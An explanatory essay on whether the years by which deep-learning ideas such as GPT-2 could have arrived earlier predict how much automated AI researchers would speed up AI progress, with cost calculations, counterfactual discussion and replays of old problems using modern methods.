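# From "it could have been invented earlier" to forecasts of how much automated researchers would speed up AI

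## The inference from past delays to future speed

AI companies already use AI systems to write code, read research papers and generate training data, and some expect these systems to take over AI research entirely. Forecasters disagree widely about how much faster AI would then improve. The heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence have supported a joint statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress".

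One way to make this prediction is to look at the history of deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. If its main ideas arrived years later than they could have, then more or better researchers might have found them sooner, and a very large number of automated researchers might find the next ones quickly. If the ideas arrived about as soon as computers could make use of them, extra researchers would mostly have had to wait for the computers.

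People tell the story of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, in both ways. The blogger Dynomight calculated that BlueGene/L, a supercomputer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, could have trained GPT-2 in about six weeks with the hardware it had by late 2005. On this reading, the hardware existed some thirteen years before the model, but the ideas were missing, since nobody had yet invented the network design GPT-2 uses or several of its training techniques.

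The opposite reading starts from the fact that researchers were already building neural networks by the 1960s, but the method took about another fifty years to become dominant. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports that one explanation for much of the wait is "incompatible hardware", though it calls that explanation incomplete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* recounts that even in 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet made deep learning famous, its creators suggested that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster graphics chips and bigger datasets.

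Suppose a company replaces a few thousand human researchers with hundreds of thousands of AI ones and buys no more chips. If AI research is limited mainly by a lack of good ideas, the company should find in months what would otherwise have taken years. If it is limited mainly by computing power, the new researchers will think up experiments far faster than the chips can run them, and progress will speed up only a little. In the GPT-2 post, Dynomight tries to explain why the model came when it did and makes no forecast about automated research. Other people use the past delay to predict future speed.

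### The terms of the argument

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. A model's *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and each operation is one FLOP. Training GPT-2 took roughly 10²¹ FLOP. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, discusses a policy plan that puts the present size of training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred thousand times as many.

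A company also needs computing power for experiments, called *research compute*. Researchers typically train a small model with and without a proposed change, compare the two, and repeat the comparison at larger sizes, because many changes help small models but not big ones. AI researchers would need some of the same chips to run on. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company that uses a fifth of its computing power to run its AI staff. "Fixed hardware" therefore means a fixed total that the AI researchers and their experiments must share.

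*Research labour* is the thinking and engineering that researchers do, whether they are people or AI systems. It can grow through an increase in the number, speed or quality of researchers, and automation could raise all three at once. Greenblatt and Lifland compare an automated company with an ordinary one that has about 4,000 employees and the same chips. The automated company has 200,000 AI researchers, each fifty times as fast as a person and as good as the best human in the field.

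All this labour is supposed to produce *software progress*, the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Many writers call it "algorithmic progress", but an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, points out that much of it may come from better training data, so the wider term is safer. The essay's author guesses that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

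Training costs give a rough idea of the pace. According to figures posted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and seven years later the open-source project nanochat beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73. Part of that six-hundredfold drop comes from better chips, so only the rest counts as software progress.

The *speedup factor* is how many times faster software progress is with automated researchers than without them. Because software progress compounds, a modest factor can greatly increase a year's progress. Suppose the training compute needed for some capability falls threefold in an ordinary year. With a speedup factor of 4, four years of progress happen in one, and the requirement falls by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81-fold, rather than twelvefold. In general, if the requirement normally falls by a factor *g* each year, a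 speedup factor *s* makes it fall by *g* to the power *s*.

In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI progress accelerates as AI improves AI software, without any increase in hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, single out this case because a feedback loop involving only software could run much faster than one that requires building chips and factories, which takes a long time. Many proposals for governing AI track the stock of chips or require safety tests above some threshold of training compute, and Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would soon make such measures outdated.

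AI can greatly speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the initial jump in pace, when AI takes over the research, from what happens afterwards. If doubling the input to research more than doubles the output, each round of improvement comes sooner than the last. If the output less than doubles, the pace falls after the initial jump, because the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster than the AI researchers' ability to find them. The argument from history applies mainly to the initial jump.

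Two network designs come up often in that history. One, the *recurrent network*, reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary from each word to the next. The best language models of 2012 were small recurrent networks that, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, struggled to form coherent sentences.

The *transformer*, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that GPT-2 uses, processes all the words of a training text at once and learns which earlier words matter for predicting the next one. It is well suited to chips that do many calculations in parallel. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) measures its advantage over older designs as a saving in training compute.

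### The five steps

An *early-invention estimate* is a judgment that people could have found and used an idea a stated number of years before they did. It depends on a *feasibility date*, the earliest date at which hardware available within a stated budget could have run the idea usefully. The *delay* is the time between that date and the idea's actual arrival. For GPT-2, if the budget covers the world's most powerful computer, Dynomight's arithmetic suggests a feasibility date of about 2005 and a delay of about thirteen years.

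The reason for a delay matters more than its length. An idea was *idea-limited* if the main thing missing was an insight that more or better research could have supplied. It was *compute-limited* if the main thing missing was affordable computing power, either to run the experiments that would have led to it or to train the resulting model. An idea can be feasible on one very expensive machine and still be compute-limited if nobody who might have discovered it could get time on such a machine.

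With these terms, the inference from past delays to a large future speedup runs as follows.

1. The idea was feasible earlier. Hardware that existed well before the idea arrived could have run it, at a budget that somebody could have paid, and the result would have been useful.
2. The delay came from missing insight. During those years the field lacked the idea itself, and cheaper computers, more data or more money would not have been enough without it.
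3. More, faster or better researchers would have shortened the delay. They would have found the missing insight sooner while working with the computers of their own time.
4. Research today responds to labour as it did then. The ideas AI companies need next are held up in the same way as the old ones were, so extra research labour would bring them forward too.
5. The response holds for increases of a hundredfold or more at fixed compute. Additional researchers keep speeding things up even when labour has grown enormously and the stock of chips has not grown at all.

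If all five hold, a company that automates its research should see a high speedup factor without buying any chips. Each step can fail on its own. BlueGene/L might have been able to train GPT-2, but a shortage of text or funding could still have stopped the project. A shortage of insight might have caused the delay, but people might reach that kind of insight only after years of playing with cheap, fast machines. And a field that would have moved twice as fast with ten times the people might still move only twice as fast with ten thousand times the people, which is why step 5 is separate from step 4.

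Taken alone, the GPT-2 calculation supports only part of the first step, because it addresses only whether the machine could have done the arithmetic in a reasonable time. To get from "the pioneers were short of computing power" to "automated researchers will achieve little", those who read history the other way also have to assume that a shortage of chips would hold back a huge, fast AI workforce much as it held back a few human academics.

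### Who relies on the inference, and who rejects it

The prominent forecast that comes closest to making the whole inference is about biology. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guesses that many more talented, creative researchers could raise the rate of major biological discoveries tenfold or more. One reason he gives is that such discoveries often "could have been made" years earlier, as with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He adds that the same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Those two observations serve as steps 1 to 3. In AI, however, the researchers and their experiments compete for one fixed pool of chips (step 5), and biology does not have this problem.

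Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, commits most boldly to steps 4 and 5 for AI research itself. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he imagines a research workforce more than 100,000 times as large as the few hundred people at a leading laboratory, and argues that it could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

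Others defend much the same conclusion without relying on early invention. Greenblatt and Lifland argue from symmetry that anyone who expects a company with far fewer and slower researchers to fall badly behind should also expect one with far more and faster researchers to pull well ahead, unless there is some special reason why today's staffing sits at a turning point. Eth and Davidson find from measured growth rates that software efficiency has probably improved faster than the research effort needed to improve it. Rejecting the historical argument therefore weakens the case for a large speedup, but these two arguments still need separate answers.

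*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives some support to step 3. It catalogues 36 innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates that developers could have produced half of them even under a cap equal to the computing power used to train GPT-2. The study mainly examines whether governments could slow AI by capping compute, and it concludes that caps alone probably would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

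The doubts concern different steps of the inference. Dynomight accepts that the hardware was there but disputes step 2, attributing the delay to a feedback loop that had not yet started. In that loop, cheaper computing produces promising results, which attract the people and money that produce more ideas. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* supports the hypothesis that some algorithmic advances show their benefits only at large scale, and credits the transformer with a gain of 10 to 50 times at that scale. This casts doubt on step 3, since researchers with small computers might have thought of such an idea and seen little reason to pursue it.

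*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt step 4. It traces most of the measured gains in training efficiency to a few changes whose benefit grew as training runs grew. If that is right, some of what looked like the product of research labour came from adding computers. Forethought's notes on the finding treat it as only weak evidence against projecting past progress forward, and add that it could lower or raise an estimate of future progress at fixed compute.

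At step 5, the Epoch AI newsletter essay leans against a software intelligence explosion, on the guess that compute bottlenecks will be strong, though not strong enough to rule one out. The newsletter Interconnects carried a blunter exchange over *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. One side held that research could accelerate at the scenario's rates only if it were "entirely bottlenecked by compute efficiency and implementation difficulty". The other side replied that this condition is too strict, because the scenario's AI systems beat people at the whole job of research, and the scenario requires only that research speed up greatly when labour becomes much faster.

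## What it means to say an idea could have come earlier

To measure how long an idea was delayed, we need the date it arrived, which anyone can look up, and the date it became feasible, which takes some work to determine.

People can easily set the feasibility date too early. Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, argues that anyone who claims an invention could have come earlier has to check every part, material and manufacturing process it needs, because a minor detail can hold it up. He says the invention also has to be practical, which includes its performance, reliability and cost. In his post *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, he adds that nobody will produce it without a market.

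The writer Brian Potter, with help from the AI model Claude, examined whether people could have made a wide range of inventions earlier. They usually could not have, according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). For example, nobody could have flown an airplane before engines had enough power for their weight. Long delays therefore seem to be exceptions, though a delay of thirteen years, which is long in computing, may be too short to stand out in a survey of inventions in general.

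### GPT-2 on a 2005 supercomputer

How long a training run takes depends on the amount of arithmetic in it, the speed of the machine, and the share of that speed that the training program manages to use:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second × share used)

Dynomight puts GPT-2's training at about 10²¹ FLOP. In November 2005, BlueGene/L could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If training used all of that speed, it would take about 41 days.

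Real training runs fall well short of a machine's full speed. The speed figure comes from Linpack, a standard test in which a supercomputer solves a huge set of linear equations. TOP500, which ranks supercomputers, gives BlueGene/L's result as 280.6 trillion operations per second in *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007*. Neural networks tend to use a machine less efficiently than Linpack does. In MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson assume that training would use 25% of the peak speed of a 2012 supercomputer and 40% of the peak speed of a current AI chip. The run takes about 138 days at 30% of BlueGene/L's Linpack speed, or 129 days at 25% of its planned peak of 360 trillion operations per second.

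Even 30% may be too high. IBM's Dave Turek told Tech Monitor in 2004 that the machine would not suit every application and would do best on work that needs many processors with only modest connections between them. Training a neural network across tens of thousands of processors requires a lot of communication, because the processors have to combine their results after every step.

The amount of arithmetic is uncertain too. Dynomight chose 10²¹ after comparing four estimates, which run from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹. The lowest is based on a single pass through GPT-2's training text, although the training involved several. One of the two highest comes from a model of the same size that another group trained on fourteen times as much data. At 30% use, training would have taken between 26 and 344 days across this range. A determined laboratory could have tolerated any of these times, so the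 uncertainty matters little to the claim that the machine could have done the training.

The year is also fairly robust. When BlueGene/L first topped the rankings in November 2004, it had a quarter of its later speed, so the run would have taken about eighteen months. By November 2007, after another expansion, the run would have taken about 81 days. A run that started in November 2005 would have finished the following spring, just under thirteen years before OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019. Dynomight's post gives the release year as 2018.

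This calculation assumes that the training text was available. A reader of Dynomight's post pointed out that GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text, over eight million documents, which OpenAI had gathered from the web with the help of the discussion site Reddit, and wondered whether anyone could have done the same in 2005. The calculation also assumes that the 2005 laboratory had several later inventions. Besides the transformer, Dynomight lists the Adam optimiser (a method for adjusting a network's internal numbers), layer normalisation, which keeps those adjustments stable, and modern ways of splitting text into pieces. The thirteen years are the delay for all of these inventions together, and a laboratory with only the transformer might still have failed.

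### How the date moves with the budget

Dynomight gives BlueGene/L's price as $290 million, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002) shows that this sum paid for two supercomputers, BlueGene/L and the more expensive ASCI Purple. Tech Monitor put BlueGene/L's share at around $100 million.

GPT-2 itself cost far less. The $43,000 that Willison posted is the price of renting 32 of Google's AI chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. The evidence for this figure is thin. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* credits it to a 2019 Reddit thread and a page describing the model, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a figure.

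The two prices are not directly comparable, because one is for buying a machine and the other is for renting chips for a week. Suppose BlueGene/L had a working life of seven years, the figure Brown and Fogelson use for a later supercomputer. A run of 138 days would then use about 5% of that life, or $5.4 million of the purchase price. Electricity, at the power use and price that Tech Monitor reported, would add about $0.6 million. So the 2005 run would have cost about $6 million, roughly 140 times what OpenAI is supposed to have spent. It would also have required the nuclear weapons laboratory to lend its computer.

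A smaller laboratory could have bought the same technology on a smaller scale. In *IBM's Blue Gene Supercomputer is For Sale* (2004), Boulton reported that IBM was selling the system from $1.5 million and that a single rack had a peak speed of 5.7 trillion operations per second. At 30% of that speed, one rack would have needed more than eighteen years to train GPT-2. A team that started in November 2004 would have finished in 2023, four years after OpenAI. To finish within a year, it would have needed nineteen racks, costing about $28 million if each sold for the starting price.

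The price of computing falls quickly. Brown and Fogelson estimate that the computing for a present-day frontier model, which they take to need 10²⁶ FLOP, would cost about $105 million on current chips and $12 billion on 2012 hardware. In 1946, on ENIAC, the first programmable general-purpose electronic computer, it would have cost about $9 billion trillion, or 70 million times the present yearly output of the world economy. These estimates leave out the cost of inventing the algorithms and collecting the data.

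The $12 billion estimate for 2012 calls for the same caution as the price of BlueGene/L. It is based on Titan, the fastest supercomputer of that year, and covers only the machine time used. One Titan would have taken about 470 years to do the job, so a company that wanted its model within a year would have had to buy about 470 of them at $97 million each, or about $46 billion in dollars of the time.

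On these figures, the price of a fixed amount of training fell 114-fold from 2012 to 2026, or about 1.4-fold a year, compared with about 1.5-fold a year from 1946 to 2012. (The article gives the total fall for the earlier period as 719 trillion-fold, but its dollar figures imply about 750 billion-fold.) At these rates, a budget ten times larger moves the feasibility date five and a half to seven years earlier.

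This gives very different delays for GPT-2 depending on the budget. With $43,000, the feasibility date is 2019 and there is no delay. With $430,000, it is 2012 or 2013. With $4.3 million, it is between 2005 and 2008, which fits the BlueGene/L calculation reasonably well. An early-invention estimate that leaves out the budget is therefore close to meaningless. These budgets cover only the final training run, and anyone discovering the method would also have needed money for failed experiments.

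The date also depends on which version of the idea we imagine people in the past having. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* described a 2024 project that reproduced GPT-2 on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. By early 2026, the nanochat project needed only about three hours on the same kind of machine. If nanochat ran the chips at the 40% utilization that Brown and Fogelson assume, its run took about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, around a thirtieth of Dynomight's figure for the original. The single $1.5 million rack from 2004 could have done that in about eight months. By this arithmetic, one rack would have been enough with the methods of 2026, though far too slow with those of 2019.

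### Five things that could have been different

Saying that an idea could have come earlier always means that it could have if something had been different. People who discuss AI's history imagine changing at least five different things, and often switch between them without noticing.

1. Hand over the finished idea. Researchers in 2005 receive the complete design of GPT-2 and only have to build it.
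2. Reveal that the goal is reachable. They learn that a large enough language model will write useful text, but nobody tells them how to make one.
3. Add researchers. The field has ten or a hundred times as many people of the same ability, with the same computers.
4. Make the researchers faster or better. The same number of people think more quickly, or have better judgment about what to try.
5. Add computing power. The same people get bigger machines, or get them sooner.

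In both the BlueGene/L calculation and Brown and Fogelson's cost estimates, the idea is already known. Automating a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would mean adding researchers and making them faster or better, but the AI researchers would still have to find the next idea themselves, and they might not know beforehand that it exists.

Giving an old field the right idea on the first day sets an upper limit on what more or better researchers could have achieved by finding that idea themselves with the same machines, because they could not have found it any sooner. If researchers in 2005 could have done nothing with the design of GPT-2, a larger field would not have produced GPT-2 in 2005 either. If they could have built it at once, a larger field might have found it anywhere from a month to a decade early. A long delay therefore means that extra researchers might have found the idea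 sooner, but it does not show how much sooner.

Dynomight also considers revealing only the goal. Suppose civilisation collapses, and a thousand years later people have rebuilt the technology of 2005. All they remember about language models is that 10²¹ FLOP and a huge amount of text are enough to train one that generates useful text. Dynomight thinks they would build such a model sooner than we did, but admits this is debatable. They would be like Romans who found a chest of gold labelled as coming from an island in the Atlantic, which would give them a reason to pay for ships without teaching them how to build them.

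If that is right, GPT-2 was delayed partly because people did not know the project was worth paying for, and more researchers would have removed this doubt only by producing evidence. Dynomight concludes that once a company has demonstrated a new capability, its rivals know the goal is reachable and will invest, even if the company keeps every technical detail secret.

Adding computing power can change which ideas people find as well as which ones they can run. Researchers at MIT FutureTech suggest that if earlier researchers had had more computing power and training data, they might have found the missing algorithms sooner, because impressive results would have shown them which directions were promising. In that case, more computing power would also have led to better ideas, and nobody could credit the improvement to just one of the two.

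### A world without transformers

A counterfactual that changes only one idea still needs more detail than people usually give. The essayist Gwern and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano ran into this problem around 2021, in an online argument about how suddenly AI might advance. Gwern imagined that nobody had invented the transformer. Recurrent networks, the older design, seemed to stop benefiting much from extra size at around 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). So in Gwern's alternative history, OpenAI spends $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, gets poor results, and progress across the field stalls for a long time. Gwern thought the record had already confirmed this, since no improved recurrent network had appeared to continue the trend.

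Christiano replied that nobody can simply observe a counterfactual, because it depends on what other research people would have done and how well it would have gone. The shortage of good recurrent networks when transformers are widely available is weak evidence about what researchers would have developed if they had badly needed an alternative.

Christiano was also unsure which hypothetical world Gwern meant. When the transformer appeared, researchers were already combining recurrent networks with attention, a mechanism that lets a model pick out the relevant parts of a text. Perhaps in Gwern's world someone had proposed attention in 2014 and nobody had taken it up. Or perhaps everybody used it to connect an input text to an output text, as in translation, but nobody thought of applying it within a single text, as transformers do. Christiano said he might agree with Gwern about the consequences,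 depending on which world Gwern meant, but that he was less interested in a world he found implausible.

His objection applies equally to bringing an idea forward. Suppose that, without the transformer, researchers would have found a nearly equal design within a year. Then losing the transformer would have delayed the field by about a year, even if people could have built one a decade before they did. An estimate of the transformer's own delay doesn't measure how soon a substitute would have appeared. This is easy to overlook in hindsight, because a known idea looks like the only one available. In *You Could’ve Invented Transformers*, Gwern sketches an openly imaginary history in which each step towards the design follows from the last, while noting that the real discovery took a huge amount of trial and error.

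### Replaying old problems with modern methods

Researchers can test at least one of the five changes directly, because modern methods often run on old hardware or at an old scale. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1989. The network read handwritten digits in postal codes, and Karpathy believes it was the first real-world use of a neural network trained end to end with backpropagation, which is still the standard training method. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

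The original data no longer seem to exist, so he built a substitute from a later collection of digits. His copy of the network made 82 errors on 2,007 test images, compared with 102 in the 1989 paper. He then kept the images and the approximate size of the network fixed and added later inventions one after another.

| Version of the network | Errors on 2,007 images |
|---|---|
| 1989 design, rebuilt | 82 |
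| With a modern measure of error during training | 87 |
| And a modern optimiser | 72 |
| And slightly shifted copies of the training images | 43 |
| And dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), with a simpler activation function | 32 |
| 1989 design with seven times as many training images | 54 |
| All the changes and the extra images | 24 |

This replay used ideas that had already been worked out, and they removed about 60% of the errors. On the 1989 workstation, the best version without extra images would have taken almost 12 days to train, and all five runs leading up to it would have taken about four weeks. A laboratory of the time could have managed that if it had known what to try. Karpathy already knew, and when he tried something that failed, such as a miniature transformer for images, he lost minutes where a researcher in 1989 would have lost days.

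After those changes, Karpathy was running out of ideas that helped, and he concluded that without a bigger computer he could have improved the 1989 system only so far. A larger research community in 1989 would have needed something he could not find among 33 years of later inventions to get below 32 errors with the same machine and images. He judged each change by its test errors, which probably makes the final figure look slightly better than it should.

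Chess allows a similar test with a clearer measure of success. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke tested how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with a modern program, Stockfish 8. He had the program play 10,000 games against handicapped versions of itself and against older programs, simulating slower hardware by limiting the number of positions it could examine. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at a speed matching a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994. In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, he estimated its rating on an ordinary 1997 desktop at about 3,000.

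Hippke also tests what would have happened if earlier programmers had been given the finished idea, and the delay again depends on the comparison. A desktop computer running Stockfish could have beaten Kasparov in 1994, three years before Deep Blue did. Compared with the best ordinary chess programs of each period, Stockfish was ahead by as much as ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The gap shrank on even older machines, where no program could do much. Hippke never ran Stockfish on a real 486, and he gave it a modern amount of memory, so the true gap is probably a little smaller. Chess programmers in 1994 would also have had to find Stockfish's methods without the fast computers that later programmers used to develop and test them.

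Both replays change the ideas and leave the hardware alone. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) varied ideas and hardware separately. A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to make a complicated logical formula true, a task that comes up throughout computing. They ran three old solvers and three recent ones on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019, and counted how many of 200 problems each solver could solve on each computer, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem.

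| | Solvers from 1996–2003 | Solvers from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer from 1999 | 37 to 73 | 77 to 106 |
| Computer from 2019 | 71 to 93 | 188 to 195 |

Running the new solvers on the old computer tests the effect of handing over finished ideas, while running the old solvers on the new computer tests the effect of adding computing power. Both changes helped by similar amounts, though the ideas helped slightly more. With only one of the changes, the solvers solved at most 106 of the 200 problems, but with both they solved nearly all of them. Better methods helped more on a faster machine, so there is no single answer to how much of the progress came from ideas. Fichte and his co-authors warn that their results might not apply to other problems or solvers.

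None of these experiments addresses the difference between having an idea and only knowing the goal. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, came closer by using AI models as the inventors. They trained three small language models to forget a famous algorithm, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They then gave each model a programming problem that needed the algorithm and told it how efficient the solution had to be. The model could test its code and revise it after failures. They repeated this for 20 algorithms and varied how much help the model got, with 128 attempts per algorithm at each level of help.

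Given only the goal, the three models succeeded in 7%, 30% and 35% of attempts on average. A general hint about the approach raised these rates to 13%, 39% and 41%. A step-by-step description in words, which nearly gives the full idea, raised them to 47%, 73% and 73%. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded from the goal alone. Knowing that a solution existed, and even how fast it had to run, helped much less than knowing the method. The forgetting was imperfect, so the success rates from the goal alone may be too high because the models may have remembered more than they should.

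Knowing the method is not always enough either. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can match the next record in a competition to train a version of GPT-2 quickly, given the training program from the previous record. The agents, which used models from early 2025, struggled even when they also received pseudocode or a short paper describing the improvement. Today's models are far more capable, but the result shows that someone given an idea still has to get it working.

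Nobody can rerun the 1990s with ten times as many researchers, but the forgetting experiment gives a small hint about the difference between more researchers and better ones. One of its models, trained to answer directly, failed in all 128 attempts to rediscover Huffman coding, a method of compressing data, when given only the goal. A model of the same size, trained to reason at length before answering, succeeded 94% of the time. Another hundred copies of the weaker model would probably have achieved little. But the copies worked alone, so they could not build on each other's partial results as researchers in a field do.

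## Turning years of delay into a rate of progress

Converting a delay into a speedup factor requires a starting year, because a delay is a length of time and a speedup factor is a ratio between two rates. GPT-2 came about thirteen years later than it could have on a national laboratory's budget. Suppose that better researchers could have saved all thirteen years. According to MIT FutureTech, Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron, in 1957. Counting from then, GPT-2 took 62 years and would have taken 49, so progress would have been 1.3 times as fast. Counting from 1990, when Jeffrey Elman proposed using recurrent networks to predict the next word, it would have taken 16 years instead of 29, a factor of 1.8. Counting from 2000, the factor is about 3. The history of GPT-2 gives no basis for choosing among these starting years.

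To do better, we need a model of what each idea was waiting for.

### A model with four ideas

The model here is deliberately crude and its numbers are imaginary. Ideas come in a fixed order, and researchers start looking for each one when the one before it arrives. An idea arrives once researchers have found it and the hardware can run it, whichever happens later:

arrival = the later of (feasibility date) and (previous arrival + research time ÷ research speed)

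The research time is how long the search takes at normal speed. Suppose work begins at the start of 2000 and each of four ideas takes five years of research. Hardware that can run them becomes available in 2002, 2005, 2008 and 2012, respectively.

| | Idea 1 | Idea 2 | Idea 3 | Idea 4 | Time for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal research speed, historical hardware | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 20 years |
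| Tenfold speed, historical hardware | 2002 | 2005 | 2008 | 2012 | 12 years |
| Tenfold speed, 2012 hardware from the start | mid-2000 | 2001 | mid-2001 | 2002 | 2 years |
| Tenfold speed, hardware frozen at the 2005 level | mid-2000 | 2001 | never | never | never |

At normal speed, the hardware is always ready before the researchers are, by three, five, seven and eight years. A historian looking back from 2020 would correctly conclude that ideas had limited the field the whole time.

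With research ten times as fast, each search takes six months. The researchers find the first idea in mid-2000 and then wait until 2002 for a machine that can run it. They also have to wait for machines that can run the other three, so every idea arrives on its feasibility date. The whole sequence takes twelve years instead of twenty, a speedup of only 1.67.

The researchers achieve the full factor of ten if they have 2012 hardware from the start, because they never have to wait for better hardware. If they only ever have 2005 hardware, they find two ideas within a year and then no more, and ordinary researchers with ordinary hardware overtake them in 2015. A company that automates its research without buying more chips is most like the case with fixed 2005 hardware, since it starts with all the hardware it will ever have.

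These results depend heavily on the research time, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose we keep the tenfold speed and the historical hardware and change only the five years of research assumed for each idea. If each idea took two years to find, ordinary researchers would deliver all four on their feasibility dates, and faster ones would gain nothing. At ten years each, the total time would fall from 40 years to 12, a speedup of 3.3. At thirty years each, it would fall from 120 years to 12, a speedup of ten.

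The exact research speed matters much less here. With five-year ideas, researchers finish in 2012 whether they work at 1.67 or 1,000 times the normal speed.

The model also leaves a lot out. Real researchers look for many ideas at once, and ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If better hardware also helps people discover ideas, as MIT FutureTech argues, freezing the hardware slows progress more than the table suggests.

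### A single jump or a lasting speedup

Suppose a new idea becomes feasible every three years, starting in 2002, and each one arrives five years late. The ideas would arrive in 2007, 2010, 2013, 2016 and so on. But at the start of 2012, research suddenly becomes extremely fast. Two ideas are feasible but undiscovered, one since 2008 and the other since 2011, and researchers find both within weeks. The next idea arrives in 2014 instead of 2019, and the one after that in 2017 instead of 2022.

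The field has jumped ahead by five years, but it still gets one new idea every three years. If the delay is constant, ideas already arrive as often as hardware makes them feasible, so removing the delay brings every later idea forward by the same amount without changing the rate.

A lasting speedup is possible only if the delays have been getting longer. In the four-idea example, the feasibility dates span ten years, from 2002 to 2012, while the normal arrival dates span fifteen. Researchers who could keep up with the hardware would therefore produce ideas 1.5 times as often, for as long as the hardware kept improving. In general, if the delay grows by *g* years for every year of hardware progress, the lasting speedup is 1 + *g*. The thirteen years for GPT-2 are a single delay, so we cannot tell from them whether delays were growing.

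Two published growth rates allow a rough guess at the lasting speedup. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates that the computing used in the experiments behind new ideas grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the quarter of ideas that needed almost none to test. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If ideas needed all the computing that researchers used on them, and researchers' access to computing grew as fast as training runs did, then each year of hardware growth covered about a year and a half of growth in what new ideas needed (log 4.1 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 1.5). Delays would then have been growing, and the lasting speedup would be about 1.5. The 95% interval for the first growth rate, 1.9 to 3.4, gives a speedup between 1.2 and 2.3.

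The conclusion reverses at a fixed budget. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the computing needed for new ideas grew faster than the amount a fixed budget could buy, and delays at that budget were shrinking.

The main weakness of this calculation is that researchers with bigger machines tend to run bigger experiments whether or not they have to. If the computing power that new ideas actually require grew more slowly than 2.5-fold a year, the lasting speedup would be larger. That speedup also depends on hardware continuing to grow.

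Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that when AI takes over the research at a company with fixed hardware, software progress would initially be 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. An eightfold pace can continue without more hardware only while there are enough software improvements left to find.

### The stock of unfound ideas

When hardware stops improving, no new ideas become feasible, so progress has to come from the stock of ideas that existing chips could run but nobody has found yet.

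A delay does carry information about this stock. In the example with a constant delay of five years, the stock always contains the ideas that would otherwise have arrived over the next five years. If the training compute needed for some capability normally falls threefold a year, the ideas in the stock would together reduce it by a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

But the delay measures the stock of feasible, undiscovered ideas at the time. GPT-2's thirteen-year delay suggests that language modellers had many such ideas left to find in 2005, but people have since found them. The old delay is informative about today's stock only if new ideas have become feasible about as fast as people have found the old ones.

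The SAT solver experiment suggests how much a stock of ideas can yield on fixed hardware. Two decades of ideas let the best solver handle 33 more of the 200 problems on the 1999 computer, while ideas and newer hardware together added 122. Fichte and colleagues wanted problems that were challenging but not entirely out of reach for the old solvers or hardware, and a different set could have changed these proportions.

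Some later ideas were not in the old stock. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program. To play at a rating of about 3,000 on a 1990s processor, it needed roughly twice as much computation as Stockfish 8, and he notes that older machines may be unable to run such networks at all.

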